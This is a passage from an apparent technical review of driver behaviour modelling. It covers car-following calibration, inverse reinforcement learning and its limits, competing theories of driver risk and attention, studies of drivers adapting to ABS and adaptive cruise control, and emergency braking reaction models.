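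A model can also go wrong because it leaves out the driver's intentions. Treiber and Kesting describe a driver in an American recording who sped up while the gap to the car ahead was shrinking. A car-following model can reproduce this only with a negative desired headway, which would mean the driver wanted to overlap the car ahead. About ten seconds later, the driver changed lanes. The driver was probably preparing for this all along, but the model doesn't represent such plans.

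### Differences between drivers and within one driver

Some of the error comes from differences between drivers. When Kesting and Treiber fitted the IDM separately to each of the three drivers, its errors were 13% to 26% on one of their measures. When they simulated each driver with another driver's settings, the errors rose to between 27% and 41%.

Not every difference in the settings reflects a difference in the drivers' character. The fitted desired speed was 58 km/h for one driver and about 250 km/h for the other two. Only the first driver had met a stretch of open road, and 250 km/h was the highest speed that Kesting and Treiber had allowed the program to try.

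The same person also drives differently from one moment to the next. One of the Stuttgart drivers stopped at three red lights and left gaps of 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 m to the car ahead. The best single value for the standstill gap still leaves an error of about 7.9% during the stops. The stops made up only about 15% of the recording, so they explain a small part of the total error. But if a driver's standstill gap varies this much, headway and braking may well vary too.

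Some of this variation persists over time. A driver who is braking a little harder than the model predicts will probably still be doing so a moment later. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) found that accounting for the previous five seconds of driving helped produce realistic behaviour. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) warns that treating such lasting deviations as unrelated errors will bias the fitted parameters.

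Gap, speed and relative speed do not explain all the variation in driving, and *When Context Is Not Enough* (2025) attributes the rest to hidden intentions, perception errors and memory. Trajectory data contain none of these directly. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025) therefore combines American motorway trajectories, which include no measure of distraction, with recordings of people who talked on a mobile phone in a driving simulator. The simulator recordings add information about distraction, but people may keep different distances and take different risks in a simulator than on a real road.

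Automated vehicles are a useful comparison because their controllers follow a fixed program. *From Micro to Macro Flow Modeling* (2025) fitted one car-following model to three datasets from automated vehicles and one from human drivers. The errors were larger for the human drivers, although most of their gap errors were below 10%. These errors are based on squared differences, and 10% corresponds to an ordinary error of about 32%, so the result does not show that the model fitted better than the IDM did in Stuttgart.

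### A fit that rewards the wrong model

A model can include this variation, for example by adding random changes to the driver's acceleration, so that it produces a different drive each time it runs. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that common ways of fitting such models can select the wrong model.

Suppose researchers calculate the squared error of each simulated run and then take the average. Over many recordings, the expected result at any given moment is:

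average squared error = (difference between the mean gaps)² + variance of the model + variance of the driver

If a driver's gap varies around 30 m with a variance of 4 m² (invented numbers), a model with the same mean and variance scores 0 + 4 + 4 = 8. A model that always predicts 30 m gets a lower score, 0 + 0 + 4 = 4, even though the real driver's gap varies.

Two other common methods have different faults. If researchers first average the simulated runs and then compare the average with the recording, they learn nothing about how much the driver varies. If they keep only the run closest to the recording, the result depends on how many runs they simulate. Zhou and colleagues recommend a measure called the energy score:

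energy score = average distance from the simulated runs to the recording − ½ × average distance between the simulated runs

The subtraction lowers a model's score when its drives vary, but too much variation raises the first term by more than it raises the amount subtracted. In the long run, the correct distribution of drives gets the lowest score.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 11 drivers who each followed the same series of speed changes up to 12 times. The repetitions make it possible to separate a driver's own variation from differences between drivers. Among the measures based on simulated runs, the energy score gave the best predictions of drives not used in the fitting. Both versions of the IDM that they tried still varied too little and missed long-lasting disturbances. Fitting with a better measure can find a model's best settings, but it can't add behaviour that the model is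 unable to produce.

Two other papers give reasons for caution about fitted values. *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data* (2026) fitted one new car-following law to three collections of data and obtained different parameters for each, so the values may reflect the roads and traffic as well as the drivers. In *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026) argue that supposedly automatic calibration depends on many manual choices that researchers rarely document, including the range of values they allow for each parameter. The desired speed of 250 km/h in Stuttgart is an example, although Kesting and Treiber did state their limits. Hickert and colleagues have published a common set of data and programs so that others can compare methods without hidden adjustments.

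### From actions to goals

The IDM prescribes how a driver responds to each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the goals behind the response. Researchers usually represent these goals as a reward, a score that the driver is presumably trying to maximise:

reward = θ₁ × φ₁ + θ₂ × φ₂ + …

Each φ is a feature of the situation, such as the distance from the centre of the lane, and each θ is the weight the driver gives it. The researchers choose the features. A program then searches for the weights that make the recorded actions most likely.

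Many sets of weights can explain the same actions. Suppose a driver changes lanes because the car ahead is 5 m/s too slow. If the driver dislikes each m/s of lost speed by an amount p and dislikes changing lanes by an amount q, the choice makes sense whenever 5 × p is greater than q. If p is 1, q could be 4, 1 or 0.1. If the same driver stays behind a car that is only 2 m/s too slow, q must also be greater than 2 × p.

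More observations narrow the range of possible weights, but some ambiguity remains. Doubling both weights never changes which action is best, and if both are 0, all actions are equally good, so any choice fits. The driver may also have changed lanes out of fear of hitting the slower car. If the researchers did not include a feature for that, the program will attribute the decision to a dislike of lost speed.

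People also make mistakes, and a recording may not show whether a risky choice was a mistake or deliberate. A driver who regularly follows at a headway of 0.7 seconds may understand the danger and accept it to save time, or may want to be safe but underestimate the danger. If the driver accepts the risk, a vehicle modelled on the driver and intended to serve the driver's goals would keep the same headway, but if the driver has misjudged the risk, the vehicle should leave a longer one.

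Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Even complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation does not determine how much of the behaviour comes from goals and how much from irrationality. The same behaviour fits a perfectly rational person who is rewarded for doing exactly what he or she does, and a perfectly irrational person with the opposite reward, who always takes the worst possible action. Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out these absurd descriptions, because they are about as simple as any other.

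Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers need further assumptions about what people want or what mistakes they make. Some of these are easy to accept for driving, such as the assumption that hardly anybody wants to crash. Experiments on how well people judge speed and distance could support others. Assumptions about how much risk a driver willingly accepts to arrive sooner are harder to agree on, but a controller that imitates people's goals needs one. The problem is less serious for a model that only predicts other drivers.

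### A test on 3,279 lane changes

Some experimental automated vehicles use inverse reinforcement learning to predict how nearby drivers will respond to the vehicle's actions. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested a driver model that they had reproduced, with small changes, from one of the first controllers of this kind. The model's reward had four features, for keeping a preferred speed, staying near the centre of a lane, staying on the road and keeping away from other vehicles.

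Siebinga and colleagues used drone recordings of German motorways and selected all 5,581 cases in which a vehicle made a single lane change to the left. They fitted the weights separately to each case. The fitting failed in 2,302 cases, apparently because the program was moving towards weights that would reward drivers for departing from their preferred speed. In the other 3,279 cases, the researchers put the fitted model in the same place as the human driver and let it drive.

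The conditions could hardly have been more favourable. Each model faced the situation on which the researchers had fitted it and had perfect knowledge of how the surrounding vehicles would move. Every human driver had changed lanes safely, but the models behaved as follows:

| Behaviour of the model | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
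| Stayed behind another vehicle | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The model therefore made the correct tactical choice in about 40% of cases and crashed or left the road in 41.7%. If the failed fits are included in the total, it reproduced only 24% of the original lane changes.

Even when the model changed lanes, it left smaller safety margins than people do. At the moment they crossed into the next lane, the average inverse time to collision was 0.19 per second for the human drivers (equivalent to roughly 5 seconds to collision) and 0.47 for the model (roughly 2 seconds). The average headway was 1.05 seconds for the human drivers and 0.85 for the model. When the model stayed in its lane, it tended to tailgate, whereas people's headways moved back and forth around a preferred value.

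Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the crashes to the feature for avoiding other vehicles. It penalised any position within a fixed area around another vehicle, regardless of how fast the gap was closing. Human drivers often entered this area when they moved into a gap in the left lane, and the program could fit this behaviour only by giving the feature a low weight, as if the drivers cared little about collisions. Moving into the penalised area in the left lane still carried a penalty, so the fitted model stayed in its lane, and the low weight on avoiding other vehicles let it run into the slower one ahead.

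The model also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, so it could not explain why a driver would move into a slow left lane to overtake a lorry further on.

These results count strongly against this reward, but not against inverse reinforcement learning in general. Siebinga and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed area with a feature based on time to collision, and they left longer planning for later work. They fitted each model to a single lane change, but doubt that more examples would help much while the features remain wrong. Their sample contained only drivers who changed lanes, so they could not measure how often the model would predict a lane change for a driver who stays in lane.

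An average error in position might have hidden the problem, because a car that sideswipes its neighbour may be only a metre or so from the path a human driver took. Siebinga and colleagues therefore recommend checking first whether the model chooses the right manoeuvre, and only then how closely it reproduces the human driver's timing and safety margins.

### Can a controller work with a wrong model?

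A controller may stay safe with an inaccurate model of other drivers if it leaves enough room and keeps updating its plan. Siebinga and colleagues accept that such a model can be "good enough", but only if its developers define the largest acceptable difference between its predictions and human behaviour, separately for each controller, traffic situation and manoeuvre. Developers could justify this limit by showing that the controller still interacts safely and acceptably with other drivers when its predictions are wrong by that amount. Siebinga and colleagues also want developers to report how far the model departs from human behaviour, since others may reuse it in a controller that tolerates less error.

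The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the model wrongly predicts that a neighbouring car will stay in its lane, the automated vehicle may accelerate into the space that car is about to enter. If the model expects other drivers to accept smaller gaps than they do, the vehicle may become too cautious and hold up traffic. Siebinga and colleagues did not connect their model to a controller, so the 41.7% is a rate of impossible predictions and does not measure how often a vehicle would have made a dangerous decision.

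## Which theories of the driver compete?

A recording rarely shows why a driver acted, so researchers need a theory to decide what to put into a model. The main theories describe the driver as someone who corrects errors, avoids danger or difficulty, divides limited attention between tasks, or weighs benefits against costs. These theories are easier to tell apart when the car changes, for example when it gets better brakes or adaptive cruise control.

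### Drivers who correct errors

In the 1960s, the American engineer Duane McRuer developed the crossover model to describe how pilots keep an aircraft on course, and he later applied the approach to steering a car. The driver perceives an error, such as the angle between the car's heading and the road, and tries to bring it to zero. In simplified form, driver and car together behave as follows:

rate of correction = ω × (error τ seconds earlier)

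τ is the delay, and ω, the crossover frequency, sets how strongly the driver and car respond. If ω is 2 per second and the heading is off by 1 degree, the car turns back at 2 degrees per second after the delay. A larger ω removes errors faster, but ω × τ must stay below about 1.57. Above that, the corrections come so late that the car swings further each time. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit for ω is about 5.2.

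McRuer's main finding was that people adapt to the machine so that the combined behaviour of person and machine stays much the same. If new brakes slow the car 20% more for the same pedal force, the driver should learn to press about 17% less. The model does not predict that the driver will go faster or follow more closely, because the desired speed and gap are inputs to it. A driver who never adjusts to the new pedal, or who corrects in separate bursts instead of continuously, would be evidence against the model.

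Control models of this kind often use quantities that a driver cannot easily see, such as the car's rate of rotation. Salvucci and Gray (2004), in *A two-point visual control model of steering*, used only the directions to two points on the road. The near point lies in the middle of the lane about 10 m ahead and shows whether the car is centred. The far point shows where the road is going. It may be the vanishing point of a straight road, the inside edge of a bend or the car ahead. At each update, the steering angle changes by:

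Δφ = k_far × Δθ_far + k_near × Δθ_near + k_I × θ_near × Δt

θ_far and θ_near are the angles to the two points, Δ means the change since the last update, and Δt is the time since then. The first two terms keep both points steady in the driver's view, and the third brings the near point back to the centre.

Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture*, set the three constants at 16, 4 and 3 for motorway driving. If the car is 0.35 m to the left of centre, the near point is about 0.035 radians to the right. If neither angle is changing and 0.15 seconds have passed, the steering angle increases by 3 × 0.035 × 0.15, or about 0.016 radians (0.9 degrees). As the car turns back, the far angle might shrink by 0.0005 radians and the near angle by 0.001 radians before the next update. The first two terms then subtract 0.012, and the steering angle increases by only about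 0.003 radians. To change lanes, the simulated driver switches to the two points of the new lane, and a cap on the third term prevents a violent swerve.

If people steered worse when they could see only a near and a far part of the road, that would be evidence against the two-point model. The original evidence came from only three drivers, and another team could not reproduce it. Neumann and Deml (2011), in *The Two-Point Visual Control Model of Steering*, therefore tested 42 students in a simulator with tight bends. The students saw either the whole road or two narrow strips of it, one 8.3 m ahead and the other 0.85 seconds ahead. Hiding the rest of the road did not significantly affect how steadily they kept their position in the lane, and it made their heading steadier.

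However, Neumann and Deml excluded eight participants, mainly for straying too far out of the lane, and nearly all such errors happened when most of the road was hidden. The two strips were enough for most people, but perhaps not for everyone. The experiment also did not test whether drivers look at the inside edge of a bend. Other researchers think they look at the point they want to reach.

### Drivers who manage danger or difficulty

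Steering models do not explain why one person chooses 100 km/h and another 120. In 1938, the psychologists James Gibson and Laurence Crooks proposed that a driver sees a "field of safe travel", the paths the car can take without hitting anything. The field contains the minimum stopping zone, the distance the car needs to stop. The driver steers into the middle of the field and adjusts speed to keep a comfortable ratio between the field and the stopping zone.

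Gibson and Crooks concluded that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer. Suppose a driver can see 150 m of clear road and wants that to be twice the braking distance. With brakes that slow the car at 6 m/s², the driver can travel at 30 m/s, because braking takes 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 m. At 8 m/s², the driver can travel at about 34.6 m/s and still stop in 75 m. The theory would be wrong about a driver who knew the new stopping distance but kept the old speed and let the margin grow. ACC does not shorten the stopping distance, so the theory gives no direct reason for drivers to go faster with it.

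The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde compared the driver to a thermostat. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people compare the risk they perceive with a target level they are willing to accept, and change their behaviour until the two match. The target depends on the benefits and drawbacks of risky and cautious behaviour. If the theory is right, a driver with better brakes will drive faster, leave a shorter gap or take some other risk until the accident risk is back at the target. ACC should have the same effect if it makes driving feel safer.

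The Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala argued in the 1970s that drivers normally feel no risk. They keep safety margins out of habit and become alarmed only when a margin gets too small. Motives such as hurry or showing off lead them to drive faster. In this zero-risk theory, better brakes may lead to higher speeds if the driver has a reason to hurry, but no mechanism returns the accident rate to its previous level.

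The Irish psychologist Ray Fuller proposed that drivers control the difficulty of driving, which is the demand of the road compared with their own capability. If so, better brakes should matter most where stopping is difficult, as on a wet road. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) makes driving easier almost everywhere it works, so the driver may speed up or start doing something else.

Wilde and Fuller expect drivers to monitor a feeling all the time, whereas Näätänen and Summala expect the feeling to arise only above a threshold. In 2008, Fuller and colleagues showed people films of roads at different speeds. Ratings of difficulty and of the feeling of risk rose together from the slowest speeds, but estimates of how likely a crash was stayed near zero until a certain speed. This suggests that drivers do not continuously estimate the probability of an accident to guide their driving. A simulator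 experiment published by Ben Lewis-Evans and Talib Rothengatter in 2009 found a threshold for the feeling of risk as well, which fits Näätänen and Summala's theory better.

### Drivers with one attention to share

A driver dialling a phone number may want the same speed and gap as before and still drive worse. Salvucci's model explains this by the limits of human thought. It runs in ACT-R, a cognitive architecture (a general simulation of human memory, perception and reasoning). Researchers also use ACT-R to model tasks such as air traffic control.

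The simulated driver can look at one thing while moving a hand, but can think about only one thing at a time. Thinking consists of rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that", and each rule takes 50 milliseconds. Looking at the near point, looking at the far point and adjusting the controls takes three rules, so the driver can update steering and speed at most every 150 milliseconds. At 30 m/s, the car covers 4.5 m in that time. If a step in dialling a phone adds half a second (an invented number), the car covers about 20 m between updates.

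After each update, if the car is steady in its lane, there is a 20% chance that the driver checks one of four areas (the left or right lane, ahead or behind). The driver therefore checks each area about once in 20 cycles, or every 3 seconds at best. The driver remembers the cars seen there, but the memories fade. In the right-hand lane, the driver considers overtaking when the headway falls below 2 seconds. The driver first tries to recall any cars in the next lane, then checks for them, and does not overtake if one is within 40 m. This limit does not depend on how fast the other car is approaching, a weakness that also affected the reward Siebinga and colleagues tested.

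Salvucci reports that the model reproduces how people steer, where they keep the car in the lane and where they look. He chose the steering constants that gave the best match and set most of the other values by informal observation, so the match does not test the model on unseen behaviour. The model's predictions about forgotten cars were still untested.

In a 2017 review, Johan Engström and colleagues found that purely mental distractions often make drivers keep their lane more steadily, although they impair less practised parts of driving. If thought is a single bottleneck, these distractions should instead delay steering and make the car wander. One explanation is that experienced drivers steer almost automatically, which would mean that steering depends less on the bottleneck than the model assumes.

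Better brakes change nothing in Salvucci's model, because the preferred following headway is fixed at 1 second. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) would also have little effect, because steering and speed control share the same three rules and the driver would still need all three to steer. A modeller who expects drivers to adapt would have to add a reason for them to do so.

### Drivers who weigh costs, and drivers who expect others to

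Economists start with the reason. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that a safety device makes risky driving cheaper, so people will do more of it. Suppose a driver wants to minimise

cost per kilometre = a ÷ v + r × v²

where v is the speed, a is the value of the driver's time and r is the danger of the road and car (an invented formula). The first term falls with speed and the second rises. The lowest cost is at v = (a ÷ 2r)^⅓. If better brakes reduce r by 20%, the best speed rises by 7.7%. The expected cost of accidents then falls by about 7%, instead of the 20% it would have fallen at the old speed.

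Unlike Wilde's driver, this driver keeps part of the added safety. The amount depends on the shape of the costs, so almost any change in speed will fit some version of the theory. The problem is worse when researchers infer the costs from the same behaviour they are trying to explain, as inverse reinforcement learning does with rewards. They can test the theory by fixing the costs in advance or by looking for inconsistent choices. Satisficing drivers, for example, would keep an acceptable speed even when a better one was available.

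When two drivers meet, the best action for each depends on the other. In 1999, the Japanese engineer Hideyuki Kita modelled merging onto a motorway as a game between the merging driver and the driver already in the lane. The payoffs below are invented, with the merging driver's first:

| | Driver in the lane makes room | Driver in the lane keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Merging driver moves over | 3, 2 | −10, −10 |
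| Merging driver waits | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |

Two outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither driver would gain by changing alone. Either the merging driver moves over and the other makes room, or the merging driver waits and the other keeps going. The payoffs do not determine which will happen. A driver who visibly commits first gets the better outcome, so a model also has to specify who moves first or how the drivers signal.

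Unlike a car-following model, this approach accounts for how the driver in the lane may slow down because of what the merging driver is about to do. But it assumes that drivers do a good deal of reasoning in a second or two. It would be evidence against the approach if drivers ignored clear changes in what the other driver stands to lose, or if both drivers repeatedly hesitated where the model predicts that one will go first.

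Game theory can also divide control between the driver and the automation inside a car. In their review of shared control, Wang and colleagues list it alongside fixed rules as a way to decide how much each contributes. The driver and the automation may have different target paths.

### The predictions side by side

Some of these predictions come directly from the theories, and others require an assumption about what the driver notices.

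| Theory | With better brakes | With ACC | What an engineer might build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | Lighter braking, same speed and headway | Driver stops correcting the gap; no reason to change the set speed | Lane-keeping assistance that allows for the driver's delay |
| Field of safe travel | Higher speed or shorter headway, same relative margin | Little change unless the margin looks larger | A controller that slows down when it can see less clear road |
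| Risk homeostasis | More risk-taking until risk returns to the target | Higher set speed or another risk, if ACC feels safe | Rewards for accident-free driving |
| Zero-risk theory | Higher speed if the driver is in a hurry and feels no alarm | Higher set speed under the same conditions | Minimum time margins that the driver cannot reduce |
| Task difficulty | Higher speed where stopping used to be difficult | Higher speed or a second activity | Assistance that increases as driving gets harder |
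| Cognitive architecture | No change without a new headway setting | Little time freed while the driver still steers | Simulated drivers who get distracted and forget |
| Utility maximisation | Higher speed, usually with some safety left over | Higher speed if it saves time at little extra cost | A planner that weighs delay against risk and predicts replies |

Engineers have already built some lane-keeping assistance systems around a two-point driver model, and Wang and colleagues list designs from 2014 and 2017. The survey of safety assessment by Wang and colleagues instead recommends using models of the driver's thinking to produce unexpected behavior in simulation, such as a late reaction, which may reveal dangerous situations nobody had thought to test.

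### The dispute over risk homeostasis

James Hedlund, in a lecture in 2000, described risk compensation as the hypothesis that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. Behavioural adaptation is a broader term for changes in behaviour that the designers of a measure did not intend. Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim than either, because it requires compensation to be complete. One number expresses the difference:

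actual gain in safety = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody reacts

The value of f is 0 if people do not react, −1 if they cancel the whole gain, and below −1 if they make things worse than before. In the speed example, a gain of 7% instead of 20% means f is about −0.64. The dispute is about whether f is close to −1 for every measure that leaves people's target risk unchanged.

The value of f is almost certainly below 0 sometimes. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road safety research centre, concluded from a review that behavioural adaptation occurs with several measures, both in individual behaviour and in accident figures.

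Wilde's case for complete compensation relied partly on long-term statistics. He argued that American road deaths per inhabitant showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, although deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine. Critics replied that deaths per inhabitant fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% over the next decade. Even a constant rate per inhabitant would be weak evidence, since it would mean that people travelled about nine times as far, perhaps because they could afford cars.

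The critics also asked how an individual could sense the national accident rate and correct it. A thermostat measures room temperature, but most drivers go years without a serious accident. Wilde answered that accidents affect how risky driving seems, for instance through the news. It is hard to see how such an indirect signal could bring the rate back to a precise level.

*Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a printed debate between Wilde, Robertson and Pless, discusses countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell for a while, which Wilde attributes to drivers being more careful until they realised that the danger was smaller than they had thought. This is good evidence that perceived danger affects driving, but less convincing evidence that drivers aim for a fixed level of risk, since Sweden also temporarily lowered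 its speed limits when it switched in 1967.

If risk homeostasis theory is right, authorities should try to change how much risk people are willing to take. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, Wilde describes a German programme that offered professional lorry and van drivers 350 marks for every half-year without an accident that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third in the first year and stayed there for over three decades. Drivers tend to report fewer minor accidents under such programmes, but this is unlikely to explain so large a fall. The result supports the use of incentives but doesn't show that the theory is true, because a driver who simply weighs gains against losses would also become more careful for a bonus.

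Experiments let researchers change the risk themselves. Hoyes and colleagues, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, suggested that some earlier experiments found no compensation because participants had no suitable way to take more risk. When participants in their simulator did have one, they overcompensated in some aspects of their driving. Hoyes and colleagues count this as support for Wilde. But Wilde's theory predicts that people return to their target level of risk, and overcompensating in some behaviours does not show that their total risk returned to that level. A simulated crash also has no real consequences for the driver.

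### What happened when drivers got better brakes

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking, so the driver can steer during hard braking. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that after early tests a German engineer predicted 10% to 15% fewer serious accidents if every car had ABS. But on a wet test track, drivers who had practised with ABS and could choose their speed drove slightly faster, and their emergency stopping distance was the same as with standard brakes. If brakes improve by 10%, driving about 5% faster cancels the reduction in braking distance.

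Gibson and Crooks predicted this, and f was about −1 for stopping distance. But the track result does not show that the drivers' total risk was unchanged, because ABS also helped them steer.

Researchers observed 213 taxis in ordinary traffic on their way to Oslo airport. Those with ABS followed other vehicles at significantly shorter headways. They did not drive faster, perhaps because dense traffic left no room to speed up. The drivers had not received their cars at random, so those who like to follow closely may have been more likely to have ABS.

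A study of Munich taxis avoided this problem by randomly assigning drivers to cars with or without ABS. Overall, the taxis with ABS did not have fewer accidents. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* lists six ways the drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do. The study is the strongest support for Wilde among the braking studies, but it tested only one device, and its drivers were paid to get through traffic quickly.

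The Oslo researchers had expected airbags to change driving less than ABS, and their headway results fitted this. A driver can feel better brakes at every hard stop, but an airbag does nothing until a crash. Any theory in which drivers respond to what they perceive, including Wilde's, can explain the difference. But if drivers fail to notice some improvements, they will not cancel them and the accident rate will fall, which is a problem for Wilde's theory. The evidence therefore supports partial and sometimes complete compensation for particular measures, but not a general law that risk returns to its old level.

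### What drivers do with ACC

ACC is a less direct test, because the system controls the gap and limits how short it can be. *Driver's behavioral adaptation to Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* (2014) reports a simulator experiment in which both regular ACC users and other drivers kept safer headways with the system on. The improvement was larger for the regular users. Speed fell slightly, but not significantly.

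The longer headways do not refute the theories that predict more risk-taking, because the system's designers partly determined those headways. The set speed is more informative, but the road studies disagree about it.

Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, lent cars to 40 drivers near Boston for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, the drivers were significantly more likely to speed with ACC on (95%) than under manual control (77%). With lane centring as well, the figures were 96% and 77%. When they sped, they also exceeded the limit by slightly more with the systems on.

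Varotto, Mons and colleagues (2022), in *Do adaptive cruise control and lane keeping systems make the longitudinal vehicle control safer*, found the opposite in the Netherlands. In data from four BMWs and a Tesla, drivers were less likely to speed or to follow the vehicle ahead by under 1 second with adaptive cruise control (ACC) and lane keeping than in an earlier period of manual driving. Speeding was more likely when drivers overrode ACC with the accelerator, and became more likely the longer the systems had been on.

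Several differences could explain the conflict. The Boston comparison covered only free-flowing traffic, where drivers can choose their speed, whereas the Dutch drivers also drove in other conditions. The Dutch cars let drivers set the speed directly to the limit the car had detected, which makes the limit easier to obey. Boston drivers may also have switched ACC on mainly where they intended to go fast. None of this suggests that drivers restore a single target level of risk whatever the system does.

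Some drivers may use the freed attention to drive better. Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested 29 people in a simulator. With ACC on, they held a steadier lane position but followed speed limits less strictly. The steadier steering fits Fuller's idea that ACC makes the task easier. Salvucci's original model has no obvious way to reproduce it, because automating speed control does not shorten the steering cycle.

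Averages can also hide differences between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* (2023) compared a year of speeding tickets in Israel with records of three safety systems. The systems were associated with more speeding tickets only in cars that also had parking tickets, which the researchers used as a sign that a driver tends to break rules. The records cannot show that the systems caused the speeding, but they suggest that anyone estimating f should check which drivers' behaviour it describes.

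### Which theories can be combined?

Many of the theories explain different parts of driving. A feedback controller needs a desired speed and path, and a theory of risk or difficulty can supply them. Salvucci put the two-point steering equation inside ACT-R. The equation describes operational control, and ACT-R determines how often the driver can apply it.

Boer and Hoedemaeker connect the levels in both directions. In their model, the driver keeps a running score for each of the needs that also guide route choice. Average headway and total time spent at a time to collision below 4 seconds affect the safety score. If the trip as a whole is not good enough and no better route is available, the driver starts looking for chances to change lanes and overtake.

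An engineer could use such a structure to predict that a driver in a hurry will override ACC more often behind a slow lorry. This would require giving each need a weight, and Boer and Hoedemaeker offer their simple weighted sums only as a demonstration.

Other disagreements remain after such a combination. Drivers cannot both return to a fixed level of risk and keep part of every safety gain. They either feel some risk all the time or feel none until a margin becomes too small, although this might vary from person to person. Steering either has to wait until a mental task is finished or can continue during it. A controller designed around one answer may fail if another is correct. For example, ACC that relies on drivers to notice a gradual increase in risk will get no help from a driver who feels no risk until the margin is almost gone.

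## Can one model reproduce how people respond in an emergency?

In the cut-in example, a simulated driver who waited 1 second before braking avoided the other car, and one who waited 1.5 seconds hit it. Engineers have often built fixed delays like these into their models. Recordings of real emergencies show that the delay depends on the situation, so a good model has to calculate it from what the driver sees. It also has to predict whether the driver will brake or steer, and how hard.

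### No fixed reaction time

A much-cited 2000 review by Marc Green gave typical brake reaction times of 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for events a driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common events, such as brake lights coming on, and 1.5 seconds for surprises. Heikki Summala objected that people can react to a surprise within a second if it is urgent enough.

Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, examined recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a car, lorry or bus ran into the vehicle ahead or nearly did. The recordings came from everyday driving in the United States and four African countries. The researchers measured urgency by looming. For a vehicle straight ahead, looming is roughly:

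looming = width × closing speed ÷ distance²

- Car 1.8 m wide, closing speed 10 m/s, distance 60 m: 1.8 × 10 ÷ 60² = 0.005 radians per second
- Same car at 30 m: 1.8 × 10 ÷ 30² = 0.02 radians per second

Halving the distance makes looming four times as strong. In laboratory tests, people who expect looming can detect it at about 0.003 radians per second, a rate this car would reach at 77 m. In the recordings, drivers who were watching the road seldom braked before looming reached about 0.02 radians per second, and most braked within the next second.

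The researchers' main measure was looming divided by the angle the vehicle already fills, which is approximately the inverse of the time to collision. The cut-off was about 0.2 per second, or 5 seconds from a collision. Of the 122 drivers who were watching the road by then, 20 braked before the cut-off, 80 within a second after it, and 22 later. Another 142 drivers looked back at the road only after the cut-off. All but one braked within a second, after 0.42 seconds on average, and they generally reacted faster in more urgent situations.

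The brake lights of the vehicle ahead explain little of this. In 59% of cases they were on the whole time, and in 7% they never came on. In the rest, drivers usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six.

It is less clear which visual measure drivers use. The car in the example reaches the cut-off of 0.2 per second at 50 m and the cut-off of 0.02 radians per second at 30 m, two seconds later. Yet both cut-offs described the recordings about equally well, with braking times spread by 0.77 seconds around the first and 0.83 seconds around the second.

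The recordings also leave out drivers who braked so early that nothing dangerous happened. This could explain why few drivers in the sample braked before the cut-off, but not why so many braked just after it. Markkula and colleagues used the pattern in the recordings to predict average reaction times in four simulator studies, which did not exclude drivers who braked early. The pattern explained 73% of the variation in these averages, which ranged from 1 to 3 seconds depending on how quickly the situation became critical.

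Drivers also pressed the brake more quickly in more urgent situations. *Corrigendum to 'A farewell to brake reaction times?'* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2019) corrects the unit of the published rates from m/s³ to g per second, which makes them almost ten times as large.

### Evidence that builds up

A fixed looming threshold describes the average driver fairly well. It does not explain why drivers wait until looming is several times stronger than the weakest they can detect, or why those who look back late respond faster when the danger is greater. Evidence accumulation offers an explanation for both. In this theory, which comes from laboratory research on simple decisions, a person gathers uncertain evidence over time and acts once there is enough of it. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review its use in traffic. The basic equation is:

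change in evidence = drift × time step + random noise

The drift is the average rate at which evidence comes in, and the boundary is the amount of evidence needed for a decision. In an invented example, if the boundary is 1 and the drift is 0.5 per second, the decision takes 2 seconds on average. If the drift is 2 per second, it takes half a second on average.

In models of braking, stronger looming usually means a higher drift. When looming is weak, evidence builds up slowly and noise has a large effect, so braking times vary widely. When looming is strong, everyone brakes quickly. Brake lights may also add evidence for braking, while an indicator may count against it by suggesting that the car ahead is about to leave the lane.

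Markkula and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not fit an accumulation model to their recordings. In a review, Bontje and colleagues found seven publications that compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold. Five favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement, and one favoured the threshold. The five are weaker evidence than five independent studies would be, because two used the same dataset and the other three share an author who also co-wrote the review. In one of the five, a statistical regression predicted brake timing better than the accumulation model did.

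The parameters are also hard to identify. Without noise, doubling both the drift and the boundary leaves the response time unchanged. A driver who takes in evidence slowly can therefore look the same as one who takes it in quickly but is more cautious.

### From surprise to a new plan

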